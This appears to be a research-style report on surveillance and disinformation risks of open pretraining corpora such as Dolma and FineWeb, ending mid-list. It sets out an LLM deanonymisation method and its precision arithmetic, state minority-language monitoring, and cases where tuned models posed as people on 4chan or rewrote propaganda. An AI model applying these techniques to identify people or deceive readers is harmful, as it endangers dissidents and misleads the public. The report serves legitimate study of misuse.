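# Open pretraining corpora: surveillance and disinformation risks, and whether releasers can or should restrict use

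## What is an open pretraining corpus, and what does dual use mean here?

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text that a language model first learns from. Language models are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An open pretraining corpus is one that anyone can download. Several organisations publish them, including the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Their corpora contain trillions of words, mostly from public web pages. Researchers use these corpora to build models and to study how training data affects what a model does.

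The same files are just as available to a police agency that monitors dissidents, or to a propaganda office. Releasers have disagreed about how to respond, and some have changed their own position. The best-documented case is Ai2's corpus Dolma, which the institute published in 2023 under a licence that forbade certain uses and moved in 2024 to one that requires only attribution.

### From web archive to corpus

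Developers build a language model in roughly two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large amount of unstructured text. In the second, fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions, for instance from people's ratings of its answers. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) points out that pretraining needs far too much text for people to write, label or check by hand. Software selects the text instead, and nobody has read all of it.

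Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007 and had three employees when Baack studied it. The archive holds around 10 petabytes (ten million gigabytes), according to *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026). The crawler prioritizes pages on sites that many other sites link to, so the archive is an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of the web. English dominates, and some large sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech because some of its users study it. Anyone can download each crawl separately for free, and Foppiano, an engineer at the foundation, included the web address for the files when announcing the February 2026 crawl.

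An archive in that state is no use for training. *Dolma*, the data sheet for Dolma 1.0 by Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, lists every filter Ai2 used to turn the archive into that corpus and how much each one removed. Ai2 took the 24 most recent crawls, about a quarter of those available, which it judged enough for a model of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The software first stripped the web formatting to leave plain text and removed repeat captures of the same page address. A small classifier then scored each page for English, and the pipeline dropped every page that scored below 0.5. Only about 45% of Common Crawl is in English, so this step alone removed more than half of the data.

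The builders next applied quality filters, which are cruder than the name suggests. One cut every line that did not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark, and flagged 22.73% of the data. Another applied rules of thumb that DeepMind had written for its Gopher model, and flagged 15.23%. Soldaini and colleagues objected to the word "quality" in a footnote, because such filters choose text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". A further classifier removed sentences it rated toxic (1.01%), and pattern-matching rules masked some personal details. A second round of deduplication, this time by paragraph, flagged another 19.01%. Finally, the builders removed passages that also appeared in their test material, so that a model could not score well by having seen the answers. Ai2 then published the corpus on Hugging Face's site and the software used to make it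 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The web was the largest ingredient, though Ai2 added several others:

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 24 crawls from 2020 to 2023 | web pages | 4,600 | 2,415 |
| C4 | web pages | 364 | 175 |
| peS2o | academic papers | 38.8 | 57 |
| The Stack | computer code from GitHub | 236 | 430 |
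| Project Gutenberg | out-of-copyright books | 0.052 | 4.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopaedia and textbooks | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Total | | 5,245 | 3,084 |

Common Crawl's share is larger than the first row shows, because Google made C4 by filtering the April 2019 Common Crawl. Together, Common Crawl and C4 supply about 84% of the tokens and 95% of the documents.

Dolma also records where each document came from. Web pages are identified by their addresses, code files by their file names and GitHub repositories, and academic papers by their Semantic Scholar numbers, which lead to the authors. Soldaini and colleagues noted that users could rebuild the links between documents from this metadata, and could match the page addresses against Common Crawl to recover the original pages. Dolma has no list of authors, and Ai2 had no information about who wrote the vast majority of the human-written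 documents. Still, anyone with a passage from Dolma can usually find where it first appeared. Auditors need this ability to trace a model's output to its source, but it also matters for surveillance.

### The corpora now in use

In *Ai2 Dolma*, Soldaini (2023) announced the corpus as the largest open dataset to date. It is no longer the largest, and Ai2 has since built a bigger version. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, Dolma 3, which began with 104 crawls holding 252.6 billion documents. Filtering by length, spam, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original documents.

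The team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 quality grades. Ai2's download page for the corpus, *Dolma 3 Pool*, names folders by topic and grade, so users can download only the political pages. The whole pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, and Ai2 drew from it the mix of 5.93 trillion tokens on which it trained its Olmo 3 models. Other groups also use that mix. *SwaFlow* (November 2026), a paper on an unusual type of language model, used it for training and reports its size as 6.35 trillion tokens. Both counts are right because different models' software can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so sizes from different sources compare only loosely.

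Hugging Face releases the other big web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. FineWeb is an English collection made from Common Crawl, and it now exceeds 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). In *FineWeb datasets*, the company says it aims to lower the barriers for anyone who wants to pretrain a strong model. FineWeb-2 does the same for more than 1,800 other languages, according to Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page.

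Two further corpora avoid unlicensed web text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the University of Toronto, the research group EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Ai2 and other organisations, gathers eight terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text from 30 sources. The team trained two models on it that roughly matched Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, using similar computing budgets. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe *Common Corpus*, a multilingual corpus released by the French company Pleias, as about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text.

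Builders are still getting more data from the same archive. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) describes how the rules of thumb were replaced with a language model's judgement, distilled into small, fast filters, to produce the 17.1-trillion-token Atlantic-CC.

Builders of open models also depend on the labs that release corpora. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project to train language models, combined 152 open datasets into a starting pool of 25.25 trillion tokens, most of which came from a handful of labs. If those labs changed their terms, nearly every builder of fully open models would be affected. The largest companies would not, since, as Hall observes, they seem to have switched to their own crawlers.

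### How open is open?

People call all of these corpora open but mean different things by it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into tiers. The paper followed a June 2024 meeting of 30 practitioners convened by Mozilla and EleutherAI.

In tier 1, the builder discloses the sources and processing steps well enough for someone else to produce a substantially similar dataset, but need not release the data. Google's original release of C4 was in this tier because it gave users the code and instructions to build the corpus themselves. In tier 2, the builder also lets anyone download the finished corpus, but does not claim that the documents in it are openly licensed. Dolma, FineWeb and the Pile, an earlier corpus from EleutherAI, are in tier 2. In tier 3, every component must also be free for anyone to use, change and share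 for any purpose. The examples given are the Common Pile and Common Corpus.

Because a tier 3 corpus must be usable "for any purpose", a corpus whose licence forbids surveillance or any other use cannot qualify. A releaser therefore has to choose between the most open tier and a licence that prohibits harmful uses.

The tiers also separate the licence on a collection from the rights in each document, which many users confuse. Some legal systems give whoever gathers and arranges data a right in the arrangement, as the EU does with its database right. The compiler can license that right, but not the newspaper article or blog post inside, which still belongs to whoever wrote it. Baack and colleagues report that many people mistakenly believe Dolma is openly licensed because the collection carries ODC-BY, a database licence that asks only for attribution. Kandpal and colleagues make the same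 point about FineWeb. Because the compiler owns so little of what is in a web corpus, a releaser has only weak control over it. Use restrictions have to rest either on the narrow right in the arrangement or on a contract with the person downloading the corpus.

Even in tier 3, the licensing of some documents is disputed. Kandpal and colleagues doubt some of the licensing in Common Corpus because it does not keep full licence information for every document and draws on OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works with a record of inaccurate licence data. They left OpenAlex out of their own corpus, the Common Pile, for that reason. Langlais and colleagues answer that their metadata gives a source address and a licence for the vast majority of Common Corpus, and that the only OpenAlex works they included are listed there under three open licences. But filtering by licence does not help if OpenAlex's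 entries are wrong, so Kandpal and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

Clean licences also have little to do with misuse. The Common Pile contains court decisions, programmers' discussions on GitHub, and the Ubuntu software community's chat logs since 2004. All of it is lawful to copy, but much of it is by or about identifiable people.

### Dual use

European Union export law applies the term dual use to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. That definition fits a machine tool better than a collection of web pages. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use for language technology as the "malicious reuse" of code, data, models and other research products that their makers created for harmless purposes. Reuse is malicious when someone uses the product to harm people, particularly marginalised groups.

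Under this definition, the maker must have meant no harm and the later user must intend it. This excludes two kinds of case. One is harm that nobody intended, such as a translation system that reproduces sexist assumptions from its training text. The other is a tool whose main purpose is already harmful, and their example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. An open corpus easily meets the first condition. Ai2 built Dolma to train its own language models in the open, and *Dolma* (2024), the research paper that followed the data sheet, cites the growing secrecy around training data as the motive. It would be dual use if an agency searched Dolma for a stranger, but not if a model trained on Dolma output that stranger's phone number, though that harm would also be real.

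Researchers also use "dual use" more loosely, to describe a corpus that could be reused in this way even if no one has abused it yet.

The definition is hard to apply to government surveillance. Kaffee and colleagues focus their idea of harm on violence, which they distinguish from sanction, meaning violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking its rules. But a security service that sorts its citizens' posts can nearly always cite a law, so a strict reading would excuse the states that people worry about most. Kaffee and colleagues can hardly have intended this, because they tie harm to how the affected groups perceive it, and the researchers they surveyed listed government surveillance among their fears. The sensible reading is looser, so that a government's own approval does not settle whether a use is harmful.

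That survey, from the spring of 2022, is small, with 48 complete responses, nearly all from Europe and North America. It records what researchers worried about and doesn't measure actual misuse. Respondents rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse on a scale of one to five. People who worked on resources and evaluation, the area closest to corpus-building, gave an average of 3.1, compared with 4.3 for those who worked on finished applications. The harms they named included surveillance and manipulation. Across all fields, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 31.8% took no steps against it.

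A score of 3.1 is a guess by people who build such things, and it isn't enough to decide whether to publish the next Dolma. That decision depends on what someone who means harm could do with such a corpus to watch or deceive people. It also depends on how much of that harm would be due to the release, since Common Crawl already offers the raw pages to everyone, and on what the releaser can still control through licences, access rules or deletion once other people have copies.

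## How could an open text corpus help someone watch or identify people?

A security service, stalker or private investigator who downloaded Dolma could search it for someone by name, train software on it to monitor what other people write, or use it to work out who runs a pseudonymous account. There is hardly any research on name searches. There is far more on state monitoring, though much of it relies on governments' and their contractors' own accounts. The best experiments are on identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts, but they didn't use a pretraining corpus.

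### Searching for a named person

A corpus is a set of text files, so anyone with enough storage can search it for a name. Dolma 1.0 is about 5.3 terabytes compressed, which fits on one hard drive. Its builders used patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet). They masked what they found and removed any page with six or more such details. Masking affected only 0.05% of the web text, and removal 0.11%. They did not mask names, and auditors of web corpora have found that patterns like these also miss contact details. A search for a name would therefore return the passages that mention it and the web address of each page.

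Ai2 says in the data sheet for *Dolma* that everything in the corpus was already public, so anyone with a browser can read the same material, or once could. People delete blog posts and forums close, and Ai2 also warns that original pages may disappear while the archived snapshot stays fixed. A post that its author took down in 2022 may therefore still be on somebody's disk. A local copy also makes searches private. A search engine can log queries and block anyone who sends too many, but someone who has the files can check ten thousand names without anybody else knowing.

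A corpus is a poor tool for finding out about one particular person. Dolma covers only English pages from some of the crawls, and it misses most of what people write on sites that block the crawler. A text search also can't separate two people with the same name. An ordinary search engine covers more and is up to date. A corpus would instead help someone who has a long list of names or wants to find deleted pages. The lack of public reports of such searches is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because outsiders can't see a search run on a private disk.

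### Training software to monitor what people write

Monitoring software collects posts and sorts them so that officials see the ones they care about. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people work in China's "public opinion monitoring" industry, and that censors traditionally combed through posts for sensitive keywords and deleted them by hand. A language model can do much of this sorting. If it handles the language well, it can recognise that a post is about a protest even when the writer avoids the obvious words.

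An open corpus could help developers of a surveillance model with pretraining, when the model learns the language. They would still need examples of posts that the authorities consider sensitive, which a general web corpus does not label. A security service has little reason to pretrain a model for English or Mandarin, because it can use an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) that already handles both. It has more reason to do so for languages that existing models handle poorly.

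The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has documented China's efforts to build language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), the large commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek, perform poorly in these languages. Uyghurs number about 12 million in China, Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each, and ethnic Koreans 1.7 million, so each group is a small market for companies in a country of 1.4 billion. Millions of people therefore post in languages that the state's Chinese-language filters can't process, and the state is paying for models that can.

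Much of this work happens at Minzu University of China in Beijing. The education ministry set up a national laboratory there in 2023, which builds large language models in all four languages. Its website lists monitoring online public opinion and analysing sentiment among its research priorities. The laboratory's researchers collect posts from minority regions, including pictures, emoticons and videos, and group them by subject. They aim to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would find emerging topics, track their spread and warn officials. Another centre at the university has received state money for similar projects, including one to track topics that cross between Tibetan and Chinese online.

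The plans extend beyond China. The laboratory says the same platform covers minority regions at home and countries along the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and India and Nepal have Tibetan-speaking communities. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence called language barriers a major constraint on counterterrorism, "maintaining stability" and intelligence analysis in neighbouring countries. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) also describes the expansion of minority-language monitoring abroad as deliberate.

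It is unclear how well any of this works. ASPI relies heavily on institutional websites, procurement notices and official statements, and calls its evidence "necessarily partial". A laboratory that depends on state funding also has reason to describe its research in terms its funders like. Still, the stated purpose is explicit, and Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reported that China had announced the launch of a Tibetan large language model that November.

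ASPI's account of these projects describes a consortium of six regional universities, in Xinjiang, Qinghai, Inner Mongolia and Guangxi, that the laboratory created to pool language data. It doesn't mention any open corpus as a source of training text. Dolma would be almost useless for such projects because its builders discarded pages that weren't in English. Hugging Face's FineWeb-2, which covers more than 1,800 languages, is a more likely source. A laboratory short of Uyghur text could use whatever the corpus holds, and each new source adds more when text is scarce.

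Researchers may have underrated this kind of use. In the small survey by Kaffee and colleagues, people who worked on text mining and information extraction named surveillance as a possible harm of their tasks, yet they rated those tasks 2.7 and 2.8 out of five for vulnerability to misuse, the lowest scores among the eleven areas listed. The Beijing laboratory does this same work when it collects posts, groups them by subject and pulls out keywords.

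### What surveillance operators have used

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that the company banned and named "Peer Review". The operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. They said it looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that reports had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not confirm any of these claims.

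One account in the group asked for help with the tool's code. Among the models the tool was meant to run on, the code most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Meta has published the model's parameters but not its training text, so this is a case of misusing an open-weight model. The tool took live social media posts as input, and an archived corpus could not have replaced them because a service monitoring an upcoming demonstration needs recent posts.

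OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes similar, later cases. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government entity, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related. Others tried to profile critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not answer either question. Most of those who wanted large-scale monitoring tools asked for design help or promotional material, and OpenAI did not see them use its models for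 the monitoring itself.

OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes accounts that did surveillance-themed research and analysed datasets. In February 2026, Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In June, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) described accounts that spread political cartoons and also sought help designing social media monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such actors combine AI with ordinary tools and may use several models at different stages.

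None of these documented surveillance operations is known to have used an open pretraining corpus. OpenAI's two 2025 reports mention live posts, transport bookings, police records and an open-weight model, and ASPI mentions pooled university data. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI sees only what people type into its own products and calls its October findings a limited snapshot. A laboratory could pretrain a Uyghur-language model on downloaded web text without mentioning it to ChatGPT.

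The link between research and surveillance is better documented in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced published papers into later patents. It covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose five-fold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The team also read a random sample closely and found that 90% of 100 papers and 86% of 100 patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia's summary. Some papers obscured this by calling people "objects". Trinity College Dublin, Birhane's university, lists Ai2, the institute that publishes Dolma, among the study's collaborating institutions.

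The figures need some care, because a patented system may not be in use, and "data about humans" is broad enough that it would presumably include a driverless car's pedestrian detection. The study also didn't cover text. But it does show that open research commonly reaches surveillance through ordinary publication and patenting, without anyone breaking a rule. If text corpora end up in monitoring tools, it may well happen the same way, and the releaser might never hear about it.

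### Linking scattered posts to one person

People who write under a pseudonym still leave clues, such as a city, a former employer or an unusual hobby. A skilled investigator can use these clues to deanonymise them, which means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person. The work takes hours, and most people have been safe because nobody would bother. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models remove this protection.

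Automated methods of identifying people existed long before language models were used for it. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews on IMDb, using only a few films per person. Their attack needed structured data, with a row of ratings for each user. Ordinary posts lack that structure, so Lermen and colleagues used language models to extract structured data from them.

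The researchers' method uses a model to condense everything an account has posted into a profile of the person. The system then searches for people who fit the profile and names someone only if its confidence is high enough. The researchers did not release their code, data or the exact instructions they gave the models.

To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, usernames and anything else that directly identified the person, then gave the resulting profiles to an AI system that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all of the rest. It therefore identified 67% of the users (the recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (the precision). Each attempt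 cost between $1 and $4.

One test involved people whose names were really hidden. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their system on the 33 interviews in which the scientist discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They had no confirmed identities to check against, so the true number is uncertain. An earlier researcher had identified six of 24 scientists in the same interviews.

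The remaining experiments matched one fixed set of profiles against another, which let the researchers compare their method with an adaptation of the Netflix attack:

| Experiment | People to identify | Precision | Recall with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News account to real name, by web search | 338 | 90% | 67% |
| Reddit account to real name, by web search | two smaller groups | 72–90% | 25–52% |
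| Interviewed scientist to real name, by web search | 33 | 82% | 27% |
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account, among 89,000 | 987 | 99% | 45.1% |
| Reddit user across film forums, among 9,781 | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |
| Reddit user before and after a one-year gap, among 10,000 | 5,000 | 99% | about a third |

On the LinkedIn test, language models found 45.1% of people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for the Netflix-style method. At 90% precision, the language models' recall fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% as the pool of possible accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000. Lermen and colleagues' figure of roughly 45% for a million accounts is a guess extrapolated from a fitted line.

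In the film forum test, the system could use only people's opinions about films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of people whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. The most important factor is how much text by the same person an attacker can gather in one place.

The method would probably work less well in practice than in the experiments. People who link their LinkedIn page from a public profile aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say such accounts are easier to identify than most. A careful dissident would reveal less. But at the study's prices, running the method on a million accounts would cost between one and four million dollars, so a state could afford many failures. The researchers list the surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the likely uses.

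### When most targets cannot be found

All 338 people in the Hacker News test had a public identity for the system to find. Real targets often don't, because they have no professional page or have never written anything revealing. The system may still name someone for these targets, but it will be the wrong person.

Suppose an agency runs the system on 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people it could find. If the system does as well as in the test, it names 67 of those 100 correctly. Suppose it also gives wrong names at the same rate as in the test, 25 in 338, or 7.4%, whether or not the person can be found. That makes 74 wrong names over 1,000 accounts. Of the 141 names the agency gets, 67 are right, so precision falls from 90% in the test to about 48%.

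Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, which in simplified notation is:

precision = pR ÷ (pR + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of targets who can be found. Among those findable targets, R is the share the attacker names correctly and W is the share the attacker names wrongly. F is the share of unfindable targets the attacker names anyway. The example sets p to 0.1, R to 0.67, and both W and F to 0.074. The value of F is the weakest assumption, because the Hacker News test included no unfindable people and so could not measure F.

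An attacker can reduce F by accepting only the most confident matches. In the experiment with the one-year gap, the researchers added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They report that their method could still find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to support that claim. To reach 90% precision at those odds, the system could give a wrong name to only about one unfindable person in a million. At most, the test could show that none of its 5,000 unfindable people got a wrong name at that setting. A single wrong name would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%.

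At the odds in the worked example, one target in ten, a few errors matter much less, and a few wrong names among the 5,000 would still leave precision around 90%. So the agency can choose between 67 right names mixed with 74 wrong ones and, if the Reddit figures carry over, about nine right names with hardly any mistakes. Its preference depends on the consequences of a mistake. An agency with enough staff could take the longer list and check all 141 names by hand, but one that detained everybody on it would detain more wrong people than right ones.

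### Would a pretraining corpus serve that attacker?

An open text corpus mostly wouldn't help, because identifying someone from their posts starts with everything one account has written, and a pretraining corpus seldom keeps that together. A document in Dolma is usually a web page. If the page is a forum thread, it mixes several people's posts, and the filter that removed lines without closing punctuation would usually have stripped out usernames and dates. Dolma's builders had no author information for most documents, and its data sheet warns that trying to infer who wrote something "can be ethically fraught" because many people choose to post anonymously.

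Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit posts but not the LinkedIn profiles an attacker could use to match those posts to names. If so, an attacker would have to get the names from the live web, and could collect the posts there too, with the usernames intact.

The exceptions depend on what the corpus keeps alongside the text. Dolma stores the address of every web page, so someone could collect all its pages from one pseudonymous blog and start to build a posting history. It also stores the names of GitHub repositories with the code, and a repository's full name normally includes its owner's account name. Lermen and colleagues thought GitHub repositories so revealing that they removed them from their test profiles. Chat logs are riskier still if the builder leaves in each speaker's nickname, because sorting by nickname then gathers one person's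 messages over years. Anthropic's interviews were an extreme case, since each file held one person's long account of their own work.

Deleted posts are another exception. A blogger who takes down a site after a crackdown may think the posts are gone when a corpus still contains them, along with the site's address. The original crawl usually contains them too, so the corpus saves work for an attacker who knows where to look but doesn't give them access to anything new.

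*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) defines a compositional privacy harm as one where every step in a chain is lawful and necessary for the result, and the information ends up somewhere that breaks the norms under which the person first shared it. An employee's complaint about a boss on a hobby forum, passed through a crawl, a corpus and a matching system to the employer, would fit if the law allowed each step. Ai2's reply that the text was public anyway addresses only one step. But the definition also requires that the harm could not have happened without the corpus. For text that is still online, it usually could have, which limits how far one can blame the releaser.

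Lermen and colleagues suggest testing whether a language model can identify the people in a dataset before publishing it permanently. At $1 to $4 a profile, a trial on a thousand profiles would cost a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with the cost of building a modern corpus. The sample should lean towards blogs, chat logs and code, where one person's words stay together. It should include only people who have agreed to take part, because identifying people without their consent is the harm the test is meant to prevent.

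## How could an open corpus help someone produce disinformation?

An open corpus is much less useful to a propagandist than to an investigator, who can search it as soon as the download finishes. It holds trillions of words that other people wrote, few of which a propagandist would want to post. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. To produce it from a corpus, someone must first pretrain a model, which takes computing power and engineering skill. The model can write fluently on most subjects, but its user must supply the message, either by tuning it on a smaller set of suitable text or by describing the desired slant in each request. The campaign also needs accounts or websites to publish the output, and people who will read it.

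*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of the tuning step, in which researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies put together four sets of extremist writing and tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model, on each. The tuned models quickly picked up the nuances of their ideologies and expressed them consistently, though the researchers could measure ideology only indirectly, for instance by the terms distinctive to each model's output. Tuning also made the text much harder for an automatic detector to catch. GPT-2 had learned fluent English from the web text on which OpenAI pretrained it, but the slant came from the extremist writing, which the researchers had to collect themselves.

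### Grover and its news corpus

In 2019 a team from the University of Washington and Ai2 built a fake-news generator called Grover to study defences against such tools (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*). They needed a large collection of news articles with headlines, authors and dates attached. None existed, so they made one, RealNews, from Common Crawl. They kept only pages from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed, taken from crawls between December 2016 and March 2019. Ordinary software then separated each article's text from its other details. After they removed duplicates, the corpus was 120 gigabytes.

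Those details made the model easy to direct. Grover learned to produce any part of an article from the other parts, so a user could enter a website, a date and a headline and get a story in that site's style. Grover could then invent an author and improve the headline. The team demonstrated this with an anti-vaccine article in the style of the New York Times.

The choice of corpus affected how well the models predicted news. Zellers and colleagues compared Grover with GPT-2 models of the same size and design on news articles from April 2019. Grover's perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text, was more than five points lower. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-2 had also learned from pages that weren't news.

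Paid raters then judged articles on a three-point scale. Articles from known propaganda sites scored 2.19 for trustworthiness, and Grover's versions of them scored 2.42. Raters were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the gain was largely one of style. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than the originals, which suggests that it mainly helped where the human writing was poor.

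Extracting Grover's training data cost about $10,000, and training the largest Grover model cost about $25,000. Rowan Zellers, the lead researcher, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that sharing the model added little danger because a serious adversary could easily afford to train a larger one. He also argued that defenders needed Grover because it was the best available detector of its own output. It distinguished Grover's articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. But the smallest Grover model was only 71.3% accurate at detecting the largest one's articles, where guessing would score 50%, so a propagandist with a bigger model than the defenders could get many fake articles past them.

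The team gave the largest model to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. The application form, the University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, also covered the corpus. Applicants had to state their purpose and agree not to spread disinformation or share the files. In September 2019 the team dropped the form for the model but kept it for the corpus, according to the project's GitHub page, *Grover* (2019). The code for rebuilding the corpus was public all along. Since anyone could now download the trained model, a propagandist had little reason to apply for the corpus.

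### OpenWebText

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version of the model because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce abuse or spam in bulk. It also withheld the training code and WebText, the corpus it had trained GPT-2 on. But the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explained that OpenAI had built WebText from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three.

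That was enough for Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, to replicate GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues describe how they did it. They took the links from an existing archive of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, extracted the text and kept what was in English. They removed near-duplicates and any document shorter than 128 tokens. Then they adapted Grover's code and trained a model of GPT-2's full size on this corpus, using about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. The copy scored about as well as the original on most of the test texts. They released the model and published the corpus as OpenWebTextCorpus.

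OpenAI had expected something like this and hoped only to gain time for discussion. It released the full model nine months after the announcement, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could reproduce it anyway. During those months, OpenAI monitored public forums and saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and it found no significant attempt to do so. The company acknowledged that states and skilled criminals were harder to observe.

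Keeping the corpus secret therefore delayed others by some months at most. An open corpus saves the work Gokaslan and Cohen did before training, and training itself has since become far cheaper. Willison (2024) relays a recipe for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on ten billion tokens of FineWeb in 90 minutes for $20.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes YouTube videos about AI, used a model trained on an open corpus to run bots that posed as people on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The model was GPT-J, which EleutherAI had trained on its corpus, the Pile. Kilcher tuned it on a published dataset of more than 134 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board where racist and antisemitic posts are common, according to the case study *Automated Trolling*. The bots then wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days, The Gradient (2022) reports, and users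 eventually spotted them because they posted so often.

Most of the model's posts were trolling and hate speech rather than disinformation, but the same steps would work for propaganda. The model learned general English from the Pile and the board's style from the forum dataset. Kilcher also put the tuned model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the company disabled access. By then others had posted copies elsewhere.

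Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm, that existing models could do the same, and that he hadn't released the bots' code. The Gradient's commentator replied that a model already tuned to produce abuse saves work for anyone who wants to build such a bot. That is right, and it applies most strongly to the tuned model. It applies less to the forum dataset, since someone would still have to tune a model on it, and least to the Pile, which Kilcher never had to handle.

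### A Russian-linked site adopts a language model

Those three projects came from researchers. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of a real campaign. It examines DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The site's purpose was to plant fabricated stories, and members of the US Congress repeated one of them, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The rest of the site was filler to make it look genuine.

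Until September 2023 the operators copied that filler almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording became original because they began using a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. In one, the model wrote that the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". In another, it identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-3. Models can be wrong about their own identity, so the use of GPT-3 is less certain than the switch to a language model.

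The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the periods before and after the switch:

- Daily output rose 2.4 times over the busier part of the earlier period. They set aside the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the effect.
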